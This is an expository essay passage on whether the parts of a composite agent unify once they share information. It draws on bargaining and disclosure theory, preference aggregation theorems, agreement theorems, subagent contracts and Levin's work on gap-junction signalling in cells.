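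The owner gains by overstating its valuation and the buyer gains by understating its own, so a procedure has to pay both to be honest. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the gains from trade cannot cover both payments. In this example, the expected joint gain is 1/6, but each department would need an expected gain of 1/6 to report honestly, so an outsider would have to contribute another 1/6.

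In one simple procedure, each department names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, an owner who values the machine at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. They trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the owner's by at least 0.25, which happens in 56% of the cases where they should trade. Since the missed deals are the least valuable, the departments still get 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this example.

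The loss can be larger with other distributions of valuations, but *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that it is at most half the possible gains when the owner's median valuation is below the buyer's. The theorem that some loss is unavoidable also requires valuations that vary continuously over overlapping ranges. For example, if the owner's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 captures every worthwhile trade.

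The right to refuse matters more for composite agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work on procedures that are efficient without a subsidy but leave some traders expecting a loss once they know their own valuations. A head office could use such a procedure if it can order its departments to take part, but it wouldn't work for parts that are free to refuse, however well they communicate.

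### When silence is bad news

Cheap talk assumes nobody can check a message. If a part can prove what it says, it may end up revealing information it would rather hide. Suppose a department's project is worth 90, 60 or 30, with equal probability. The department knows the value and can prove it by showing head office the accounts, which it cannot fake. Head office funds the project according to its expected value.

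1. If the department stayed silent whatever the value, head office would assume the average, 60. A department with a project worth 90 would therefore show its accounts.
2. Head office would then know that a silent department's project was worth 60 or 30, and assume 45. A department with a project worth 60 would therefore show its accounts too.
3. Only a department with a project worth 30 would have any reason to stay silent, so silence would reveal the value as surely as the accounts would.

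In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them will disclose everything relevant if the buyer always responds sensibly, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld. Economists call this kind of result unravelling, and Sanford Grossman reached it independently the same year. The salesman doesn't need to share any of the buyer's aims, so this is the best argument against the cheap-talk model's pessimistic conclusion.

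Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for the result: the other side knows that the informed party has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. If there is a 50% chance that the department has no accounts to show, a department with a project worth 30 can stay silent and pass for one without accounts, and head office will value its project at 52.5. If showing the accounts costs 20, a department with a project worth 60 would get 40 by showing them and 45 by staying silent, so only a department with a project worth 90 will show them.

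Limited attention also interferes with disclosure. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly infers that the remaining facts are no more favourable than the worst one it heard, but doesn't learn what they are.

Many reports within organisations can't be fully checked, but inventing them still carries some penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a range. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies a sender who is penalised for departing from a private reference point, such as an analyst's own valuation model. Even a small penalty can bring communication close to full revelation. But this happens through the sender inflating its reports more and more, and the sender may end up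 worse off than if it had conveyed nothing.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports a laboratory test of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure that also varied whether senders could commit to a reporting rule. In theory, commitment has opposite effects on how much information gets through, depending on whether messages are verifiable. The subjects responded in the predicted directions, though not all of them by the predicted amount. The models are therefore a better guide to which conditions help honesty than to exact cut-offs such as 0.25.

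### Disclosure on conditions

A part may refuse to prove something true and favourable because the proof would also expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, so a strong country 2 rejects the offer and they fight a damaging war.

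Country 2 could let inspectors in to see its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't risk a surprise attack based on a guess, because hitting the wrong place would hurt it more than hitting the right one would help. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. So even a strong country 2 may keep the inspectors out, and unravelling fails even though country 2 could easily provide the evidence and everyone knows it exists.

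The solution that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose is for each player to adopt a commitment device, which settles what the player will reveal and how it will act, depending on the other players' devices. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits it to an acceptable split and to leaving the weak point alone. For this to work, each player must be able to

- verify that what another player discloses is true,
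- check another player's commitments before disclosing anything to it, and
- bind itself to disclose and act as its own device specifies.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that players with these abilities can sustain any feasible outcome in which each expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. These outcomes can include the kind of efficient bargain that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed is impossible for traders who can only report their valuations. If a player adopts a different device, the others punish it without revealing their private information to it. In an older proposal, players disclosed their information unconditionally, which left them open to exploitation.

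DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a version for programs that read and simulate each other, extending the work on program equilibrium. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. This ensures that the simulations eventually stop, but it also makes the program slightly exploitable.

A practical difficulty is that a program may reveal its private information as soon as it shows its code, before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for private information. Alternatively, copies of the programs could inspect one another inside a sealed box that would erase its contents if a copy tried to pass on information withheld by another player's device. Another difficulty, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out, is that someone could modify the code after the inspection.

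When they wrote, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to make commitments that the theorem requires. They also doubted that independently trained systems would understand one another's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. The theorem therefore describes what parts with different aims could achieve if they met these demanding conditions.

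### Which comes first

Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. So if the parts of a composite agent share a lot of information and act consistently, the sharing may have made them consistent, or they may share because their aims already agreed.

Two firms might have identical email systems but different biases in their sales departments. In the first, the bias is 0.01 and sales sends forecasts in seven grades, so production usually makes about what both departments want. In the second, the bias is 0.3, production learns nothing from the forecasts, and the departments complain about each other's decisions. A researcher who surveyed many such firms would find that honest communication and agreement go together. But the size of the bias explains both here, and better email would not help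 the second firm. Where sharing is voluntary and nobody can check it, integration may therefore be more a sign of unity than a cause of it.

Separating the two explanations would require changing what the parts can learn without changing their aims. Verifiable evidence does this, and so does direct access to another part's memory. If production can read the order book, sales no longer decides what production learns, so the difference in their aims no longer affects the flow of information. Some cells also share signals involuntarily, through channels called gap junctions. The argument from shared information is strongest in such cases, because prior agreement isn't needed to explain the sharing.

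Access to demand data doesn't change what production and sales want. Production will now match output to demand exactly, and sales, with a bias of 0.1, will still want output to be 0.1 higher. But sales is better off than when it had to write forecasts, because its average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.01.

The department that wanted to buy the machine fares worse. If the owner can see that the buyer values the machine at 0.7, it can charge just under 0.7. The machine then changes hands whenever it should, so the firm gets the full gain, but the buyer gets almost none of it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases, in which a principal who learned everything about an agent would set terms that left the agent no better off than if it had walked away. The buyer would never have disclosed its valuation voluntarily, and it has a reason to keep that valuation out of any file the owner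 can read. If it can do that, or can record a false valuation, the file is only another message, and the owner must again decide whether to believe it.

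## Once the parts pool what they know, does the whole have one set of goals?

Even if the parts of a composite agent get past these difficulties and each comes to know everything the others know, the argument from shared information still needs its third premise, that fully cooperating parts end up acting on one set of goals. Economists have studied a closely related question since the 1950s: if every member of a group maximises expected utility, when can the group do so as well?

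### Fixed weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the classic answer. He assumed that every member has coherent preferences, that the group does too, and that everybody uses the same probabilities. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity, a condition economists call the Pareto principle. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If some members prefer the first option and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. It follows that the group's utility function W is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights:

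W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The reasoning is short.

1. If two options give each member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' expected utilities.
2. A fair coin toss between two options gives each member an expected utility halfway between the two. The group also maximises expected utility, so its own utility for the toss lies halfway as well. The same goes for a toss at any other odds.
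3. The only functions that behave like this are weighted sums plus a constant.
4. The weights must be positive, or the group would sometimes ignore or oppose a gain for one member that cost the others nothing.

The theorem supports premise 3 less than it seems to. Harsanyi assumed that the group is coherent and worked out what its goals must then look like, so he did not show that well-informed parts will form a coherent group.

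He also left the weights open. Suppose a firm can build a warehouse beside its factory, beside its shops or halfway between. Production values these sites at 10, 0 and 6, and sales values them at 0, 10 and 6. With equal weights, the sites score 5, 5 and 6, so the firm builds halfway. With weights of 0.7 for production and 0.3 for sales, they score 7, 3 and 6, so the firm builds beside the factory. The firm could be coherent with either set of weights, and its departments could know the same things in both cases.

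### When the parts differ in beliefs and values

Harsanyi assumed that all members of a group use the same probabilities. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) let members' probabilities differ. They assumed that a group respects unanimity and derives its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member, whatever the others believe.

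Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar impossibility by a route closer to Harsanyi's. Suppose two members have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of options the same way. The group can be coherent and respect unanimity only if the two members also have identical probabilities. (Larger groups allow some exceptions.)

Mongin and Pivato (2016) sketch the reason in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. With two possible states of the world, such as rain and dry weather, a weighted sum of two members' expected utilities has four terms, one for each member in each state. A single agent's expected utility has only two, each a probability multiplied by a utility. If the members have the same probabilities, the four terms reduce to two and give Harsanyi's formula. If they have the same utilities instead, the terms also reduce to two, and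 the group's probabilities are a weighted average of the members'. If the members differ in both, the terms don't reduce to two unless one member has zero weight.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so he expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel. The second, who is reckless, values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so he expects 0.85. Both value not fighting at 0, so both want to fight. A group that averages their utilities and beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning. It values the first man's victory at 0.5 and the second man's at −2, so it expects −0.75 and rejects the duel that both members want.

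Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", because the gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about who will win. This favours sharing information. If the two men compared their evidence and both settled on a 50% chance, the first would expect −2 and refuse, so there would be no unanimous wish to override.

### Averaging opinions and pooling evidence

Combining evidence can give a very different result from averaging opinions. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, a factory machine has a faulty pump, valve or motor, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Maintenance then rules out the motor, and production rules out the pump. Each department now gives the valve a probability of 4%, so the average is also 4%. But their combined evidence proves that the valve is faulty.

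The same example is a problem for a proposal by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. They suggested that a group should respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities relevant to the choice, and showed that the group can then average its members' utilities and beliefs. But maintenance and production each think that replacing both the pump and the motor has a 96% chance of fixing the machine, so they are wrong even though they agree on the probability as well as the choice.

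Dietrich found another fault in averaging. Both gentlemen had thought the second man might have a superior weapon. Suppose they learn that he does not. If the group updates its averaged beliefs on this news, it expects about 0.08 from the duel and favours it. If the two men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, it expects −0.19 and rejects it. The group's decision therefore depends on whether it averages the men's beliefs before or after the news.

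The group can avoid this by multiplying its members' probabilities with the product rule that Lee, Kondor and Ngo use, which amounts to a rescaled geometric average. Dietrich proved that, under weak conditions, a group can both maximise expected utility and update correctly on shared news only if it combines values by weighted sums and beliefs by this geometric rule. However, such a group is sure to respect unanimity only when its members already agree on every probability.

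The geometric rule also identifies the faulty valve, because each of the other faults gets a probability of zero from one of the departments. But the rule can't generally replace sharing evidence. If two parts start from even odds and each reaches 90% from separate evidence, their geometric average is still 90%, while combining the evidence would bring them to about 98.8%.

### A bet on the weather

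*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) bears on what parts should do if they have compared everything and still disagree. Critch considered two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them and want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. He proved that the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the weight it gives each party's interests over time, multiplying that weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed.

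Suppose sales and production program a scheduler that will see tomorrow's weather and then assign the firm's only lorry. Each department values the lorry at 30 for the whole day, 20 for half the day and 0 if it doesn't get it. (Critch used these values for a cake.) Neither cares about the weather itself, but sales gives rain a probability of 0.8 and production gives it 0.2. They start with equal weights. If it rains, the weights become

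sales: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
production: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Giving sales the lorry all day now scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to production scores 6. Sales therefore gets the lorry. If the day is dry, production gets it.

Both departments prefer this arrangement to sharing, because each is 80% sure of getting the lorry all day and so expects 24 instead of 20. A scheduler with fixed weights of one half would always share the lorry. One that heavily favoured sales would always give sales the lorry, which production would never accept. Critch proved for his cake example that any fixed weights leave at least one party worse off than the bet does, and the same proof works here.

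Someone who began watching after the rain would think the firm cared four times as much about sales as about production. After three rainy days in a row, each with the same forecasts, the weights would be about 0.985 for sales and 0.015 for production. The firm would seem to have changed its goals, although neither department's wishes had changed.

If both departments had given rain a probability of 0.7, the weights would have become 0.35 and 0.35, still an equal split. When the departments share beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes and Harsanyi's formula applies. This is the clearest sense in which a common state makes the whole coherent. The shared beliefs don't have to be accurate, because departments that are both badly wrong about the rain in the same way still have no disagreement to bet on.

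Whether the firm with shifting weights is incoherent depends on what its utility function may include. Critch showed that its scheduler acts like a single agent that is unsure how an imaginary coin landed. Heads means that sales is right about the weather and only sales matters, and tails means the same for production. Rain is evidence for heads. This agent maximises expected utility, but it treats the weather as evidence about what is worth wanting, and many people would say that confuses facts with values. No fixed utility function that covers only who gets the lorry would fit its choices.

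Critch stated that Pareto optimality is not enough for a good bargain. A machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a shorter version of the work, adds that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. Production, for example, would have good reason to unplug the scheduler after three rainy days.

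Sharing information can be part of the bargain. Critch suggests that a party might accept a lower weight in return for information that improves its beliefs. A part that knows something useful may therefore hold it back until the others offer it more influence. If they do, the same deal gives the whole common beliefs and new weights.

### Agreeing without pooling

Critch's parties know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that rational parties with the same prior cannot disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. In his example, two people have no idea how biased a coin is. One sees it land heads and the other sees it land tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these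 figures, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two parts can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. In an example adapted from another of Aumann's, a machine has one of four equally likely faults, A, B, C or D, and only A and D are expensive to repair. Maintenance knows which pair the fault is in, A and B or C and D. Production knows only whether it is D. The fault is in fact A. Maintenance is left with A and B, so it puts the chance of an expensive repair at 1/2. Production is left with A, B and C, so it puts the chance at 1/3. They disagree even though each could have worked out the other's figure in advance.

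1. Production announces 1/3. This tells maintenance that the fault isn't D, which it already knew.
2. Maintenance announces 1/2. If the fault had been C, maintenance would have used production's announcement to rule out D, and would now have announced 0. Production can therefore rule out C.
3. Production is left with A and B, and changes its figure to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange of probabilities always ends in agreement. It can take many rounds, and they found cases in which two parties repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step. (What agreement costs in time and effort is a separate problem.)

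But this agreement may reflect very little of what the parts know. Suppose two departments each make half of a coupling. A separate fair coin toss decides whether each half is large or small, and each department knows only the size of its own half. Asked for the probability that the sizes differ, both say 0.5. They agree at once but learn nothing from each other's answers, because each would have said 0.5 whatever the size of its half. If either department told the other its half's size, the other would know whether the sizes differ.

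Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare. If each half had a 51% chance of being large, a department with a large half would put the chance of a mismatch at 49%, and one with a small half would put it at 51%, so the exact figure would reveal the size of the department's half. But if the departments rounded to the nearest ten per cent, both would say 50%, so the result is less reassuring for parts that cannot state or interpret probabilities so precisely.

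Parts can also agree before they have learned all they could from each other. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one of two tosses, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When one announces this figure, the other moves to about 94%, because there is an even chance that they saw different tosses. If they also said which toss they saw, they would end up at 90% if it was the same one and nearly 99% if it wasn't. The parts of a composite agent that exchange only conclusions may therefore agree perfectly while the agent still acts on much less than they know.

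All of this assumes a common prior. Harsanyi defended that assumption by arguing that rational people who had always received the same information would have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect one another's opinions do disagree. He considered this evidence against Harsanyi's view, but not conclusive evidence, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors. If the priors differ, sharing every observation will not remove the disagreement, as Dai's example of the two AIs and the safe showed. Two copies of the same program may start with the same prior because somebody built them that way. The assumption is much harder to justify for two departments whose staff have had different careers, or for AI systems that different companies trained.

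### Pooled views that every part can accept

Parts with different priors might still adopt a single pooled view if each thought it an improvement. Lee, Kondor and Ngo's formalism describes this, except that each probability distribution represents both what a part expects and what it wants. In their model, pooling by the product rule can benefit every member in some groups but not in others.

They also proved that when a part gains by joining a group, the smaller parts inside it may not. In the earlier pair, both parts put 90% on outcome C and disagree about A and B, and the first part gains slightly by joining. Suppose that part is itself made of two equally weighted halves, one of which puts 95% on C and the other 81%, with the rest split between A and B in the ratio 7 to 3. The half that puts 95% on C does worse in the group, where its expected score is −0.396, than alone, where it is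 −0.229.

They also prove that if a whole can be divided into parts that all strictly gain from belonging to it, so can any whole similar enough to it. But they show that parts that are only slight variations on the whole can't all strictly gain from combining. The benefits of joining depend on differences between the parts, so parts that had already become near-copies of one another would have little reason to bargain over a merger.

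Lee and colleagues also proved that any such whole can be divided into any number of different parts, so a successful division does not show that a system really contains those parts. And because their model treats beliefs and wishes as the same thing, the model can't show what happens to a group's wishes when only its beliefs converge. The 2022 paper *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* separates the two, treating a group's beliefs as a question about knowledge and its values as a question about ethics, with no reason for one theorem to answer both.

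### The pizza contract

Parts that share every belief may still want different things. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a committee that acts only when all its members agree, and so keeps whatever pizza it has. The essay defends such committees as an alternative to a single utility function, and markets are another of its examples. A market's choices depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, who never spontaneously decide to redistribute it, so the market can be efficient without having a utility function.

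In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the committee would not last. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto an exchange. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If a utility function gave anchovy the same value as each of the others, mushroom and pepperoni would have to be tied as well, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

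Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. Whether both gain depends on how often each kind of offer comes up.

Suppose that over 100 evenings they will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy on 20, and hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni on 60. Only these 80 evenings matter. If they keep their vetoes, David gets 20 × 1 + 60 × 3 = 200 and John gets 20 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 100. If both give up their vetoes, they have anchovy on 20 evenings and pepperoni on 60, which gives John 200 but David only 180, so David won't sign.

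Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When the men sign, John gives up his veto, and a draw decides whether David gives up his, with a one-in-three chance that he does. On average, 20 evenings of mushroom become anchovy and 20 of anchovy become pepperoni, so the expected amount of anchovy stays the same and the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expected total rises to 220 and John's to 120.

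If David loses the draw, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he wins, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and a utility function can treat them as tied without contradicting the other rankings. Either way, the pair now acts like a single agent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that utility-maximising parts have an incentive to make contracts that turn them into one utility maximiser. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and leave a rigorous version to others.

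They also admit that it assumes David and John have the same beliefs about future offers. Suppose David expects 10 chances to turn mushroom into anchovy and 50 to turn anchovy into pepperoni, while John expects the reverse. If both gave up their vetoes, each would expect to lose 1 point on 50 evenings through his own concession and gain 2 points on 10 evenings through the other's. No probabilities of giving up the vetoes would leave both men expecting a gain. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal work, but as Critch's scheduler showed, the weights a whole gives its parts may shift when it settles bets among them.

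If the men disagree only because each has kept his own record of past offers, they could compare records and then sign. Pooling beliefs does the most to unify goals in this case. David still doesn't like pepperoni, but the two can agree on what each of them will give up in a compromise.

### Planning around the gaps

Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. He and Sami Petersen dispute the claim that an agent must fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid bad choices. They argue that Wentworth and Lorell's committee does badly because it looks only one step ahead and accepts an exchange only if it prefers the new pizza to the old one.

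A single agent with the same preference gaps as the committee holds mushroom. It knows that it can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but can't exchange mushroom directly for pepperoni. If the agent is short-sighted, it refuses the anchovy and ends up with mushroom, although it could have had pepperoni. An agent that plans ahead compares the final outcomes of its possible plans, rules out mushroom because pepperoni is better, and accepts the anchovy. It may then keep the anchovy or exchange it for pepperoni. Either way, it doesn't end up with something worse than it could have had, and it still hasn't ranked anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

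The reply is stronger for a single agent than for a committee. Once John and David held the anchovy, David would veto the pepperoni. John could foresee this, so he would refuse the anchovy. They could follow the plan only if David could bind himself to it, so they would again need a contract, though perhaps one that covers only this plan.

A lemma in Critch's work suggests how long such gaps can last. If the parts can randomise, any plan that can't be improved for one part without harming another maximises some weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities. An observer who saw only one plan would see something like a coherent agent, but the next plan might use different weights. If the parts could have foreseen both plans, using different weights would usually waste something, as it did when purchasing and shipping put different prices on an hour's delay. They would do better to settle on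 one set of weights for everything they can foresee. Petersen argues that an agent's foresight only partly forces it to act as though it had filled its gaps, and that this limit also holds when the agent is unaware of some of its future choices. On this view, an agent can avoid every foreseeable loss and still have no utility function that covers whatever happens next.

### A fair toss

Another objection is that a weighted sum may be a poor description of a fair bargain. Suppose two departments want the same machine, which can't be shared. Each values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the same whether the first department gets the machine, the second does, or a fair coin decides, so it gives no reason to toss the coin. Yet most people would think a toss fairer than giving the machine to the first department.

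The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. It conflicts with the Independence axiom, another of the conditions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the alternative is the same in both cases. An agent that obeys the axiom and is indifferent between two results must also be indifferent between either result and a coin toss to choose between them. Harsanyi replied that a group should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, but the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the dispute is about what those standards are.

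A rule from bargaining theory ranks the toss highest. It multiplies the parties' expected gains instead of adding them, so giving the machine to either department scores 1 × 0 = 0, and the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs had a similar reason to want a successor that would choose between their goals by something close to a fair toss.

If the first department wins the toss, giving it the machine still scores 0 and another toss still scores ¼. A group that applied the rule afresh would therefore toss again, and somebody could charge it a small fee each time. The group can avoid this by treating the first toss as binding, which means remembering what its members agreed and keeping to it. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother would rather draw lots for a present than give it to one of her two children. She needs to stand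 by the draw when the loser asks for another one.

Ngo builds on this idea in *Coalitional agency*. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, argues that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy all the axioms of expected utility. Ngo finds his arguments persuasive and notes that Garrabrant rejects one of these axioms, Independence. In Ngo's agents, one of the bargaining goals is to make all the others more systematic. A simple goal that gained influence early can keep that influence after the agent has developed far more sophisticated goals, much as childhood goals still affect an adult. An agent with one systematic goal is the special case in which the goal of making the others more systematic has overwhelming bargaining power.

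On this account, becoming smarter may strengthen the coalition. A more capable agent has more resources and can find more bargains that benefit everyone, so it may have to give up little to honour the wishes of its past selves. Ngo calls these ideas speculative. He has no axiom to replace Independence, and he worries that a coalition will become as dysfunctional as an old bureaucracy if every subagent has a say in every decision. One remedy he suggests is to define clearly which decisions belong to each subagent.

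### What is left to bargain over

Parts that start from a common prior and pool their evidence will share one set of probabilities. They will then have no differences in probability to bet on, so the weights they agree on at the start need not shift as events unfold. They will also never all favour a plan because of contradictory factual beliefs, and they can see what they would give up under each term of a contract. If they adopt fixed weights and keep to them, the whole is coherent in the strict sense. This is a substantial part of what premise 3 claims, and parts that exchange only their conclusions may not achieve it.

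Sharing beliefs does not determine which weights the parts should adopt, or whether they should maximise a weighted sum at all rather than draw lots when only one can get its way. It also does not give the losers a reason to keep to the weights. The answers depend on what each part could do if negotiations failed and what it can commit itself to doing. If production owns the land beside the factory and can refuse to sell it, it may secure a weight of 0.7 and the warehouse it wants. If sales controls the budget, the same departments may build beside the shops, even with the same information.

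## What happens when cells share their internal state?

Departments that share every belief still have to bargain, because each can tell its own gains and losses from the other's. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks that the cells of a body avoid this problem. Neighbouring cells mix some of their contents through channels, so a cell can't tell its own signals from its neighbour's. On this view, cells don't bargain with each other, because they are no longer separate parties. This is the fullest version of the idea that sharing information makes agents merge, not just cooperate.

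### A signal without an owner

Cells often communicate at a distance. One cell releases a chemical, which drifts to another cell and attaches to a receptor on its surface. A cell without the right receptor doesn't respond.

A gap junction, by contrast, is a tiny pore that runs through the membranes of two touching cells, each of which builds half of it. Electric current and small molecules can pass through it from the inside of one cell to the inside of the other, but proteins and genes are too big to fit. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, uses an injury to explain what follows from this connection.

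1. Something injures a cell, and the level of calcium inside it rises sharply.
2. Some of the calcium flows through gap junctions into the cells next door.
3. Calcium carries no label to show where it came from, so a neighbour cannot distinguish this signal from one caused by an injury of its own.
4. Once the calcium has spread across several cells, the group as a whole holds the information that an injury has happened, but no cell holds a record of whose injury it was.

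Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, calls this an "owner wiping property". Doctor and colleagues conclude that properly coupled cells cannot hide information from one another, or injure a neighbour without suffering the same effects within seconds. Cooperation is then "massively favored" because each cell, though as selfish as before, now protects its neighbours as part of itself.

Levin says a system has a goal if, like a thermostat, it detects departures from some state and acts to correct them. He defines a self as the set of parts that work towards the same goal, and its size depends on how far away, in space and time, the things it tries to control can be. A single cell might control its own acidity. Salamander tissue regrows a lost limb and stops when the limb is complete, although no single cell represents a limb. Similarly, when a rat learns to press a lever for food, skin cells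 touch the lever and gut cells get the food. Levin points out that no cell has both experiences, so the memory that links them belongs to the rat.

Having goals in this sense requires less than coherence does. A thermostat doesn't have to trade warmth against anything else, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a utility function. Even if Levin is right about how cells come to share a goal, he has not shown that a body maximises the expected value of anything.

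### Shared news and shared injuries

Gap junctions spread the effects of damage between cells as well as information about it. Calcium signals damage, but too much of it also harms a cell. By contrast, when two departments share an order book, reading about one department's loss doesn't harm the other. The argument from shared information concerns only the information, so it matters whether cells cooperate because they share information about damage or because they share its effects.

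In the example of the customer database, a department that cooperated paid 1 and gave the other department 3. Suppose two cells face the same choice, and a fraction s of whatever each gains or loses leaks to the other. A cell that cooperates then bears only 1 − s of the cost and gets back 3s of the benefit. It gains if

3s > 1 − s, so s > ¼

In this example, cooperation comes entirely from shared consequences, not from shared information. If more than a quarter leaks, each cell does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even if they never meet again and can't detect cheating or threaten each other. At s = ½ they always end up with equal amounts, so their interests don't conflict. If nothing leaks, a cell would still do better by defecting in a single encounter, even if it knew everything about its neighbour.

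Losing track of whose signals are whose could even make some kinds of cooperation harder. A department can punish skimping only if it knows who skimped, and a cell that can't tell whose signal it has received can't hold another cell responsible or recognise a neighbour's false alarm. Levin reports that when researchers gave a few cells in a frog embryo an extra ion channel, those cells recruited unaltered neighbours to build a normal-sized lens in the wrong place. Bacteria that live with flatworms can override the worms' own controls and make them regrow with two heads. Cells that respond to one another's signals as their own can act together very effectively, but a few cells or an outsider can also redirect them.

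The claim that coupled cells can't hide anything also depends on their channels staying open. Gap junctions open and close in response to voltage, and cells regulate them, so a cell could close its junctions and keep its gains to itself. Levin suggests that cells connect out of greed for information, which he calls infotaxis. A cell in the middle of a tissue can learn about distant events through its neighbours, which helps it predict what will happen to it. But a cell that could take in useful signals without letting anything valuable out would do better still, so Levin's account needs a further reason why such cells don't take over.

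### Cutting and restoring the connection

Much of the experimental evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow their whole body from a fragment. A fragment normally grows one head. Levin describes experiments in which researchers briefly applied drugs that act on ion channels, and the fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again without reapplying the drugs, the pieces also grew two heads, and this continued over several rounds of cutting. The worms' genes had not changed, and another treatment of the same kind could return them to growing one head. In a third group of worms, fragments grew one head or two at random after each cut.

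In another experiment, temporarily exposing fragments to a drug that blocks gap junctions caused them to grow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, which diverged from their own 100–150 million years ago. The worms later remodelled these heads into the normal shape.

These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals help cells to settle what they will build together. They are weaker evidence that the signals stop cells from pursuing conflicting interests. After the drug disrupted their connections, the flatworm cells still cooperated, and together they built an orderly head of the wrong kind. If coupling were the only thing that united their interests, one would expect something closer to a tumour. (The disruption was temporary, so this is a mild test.)

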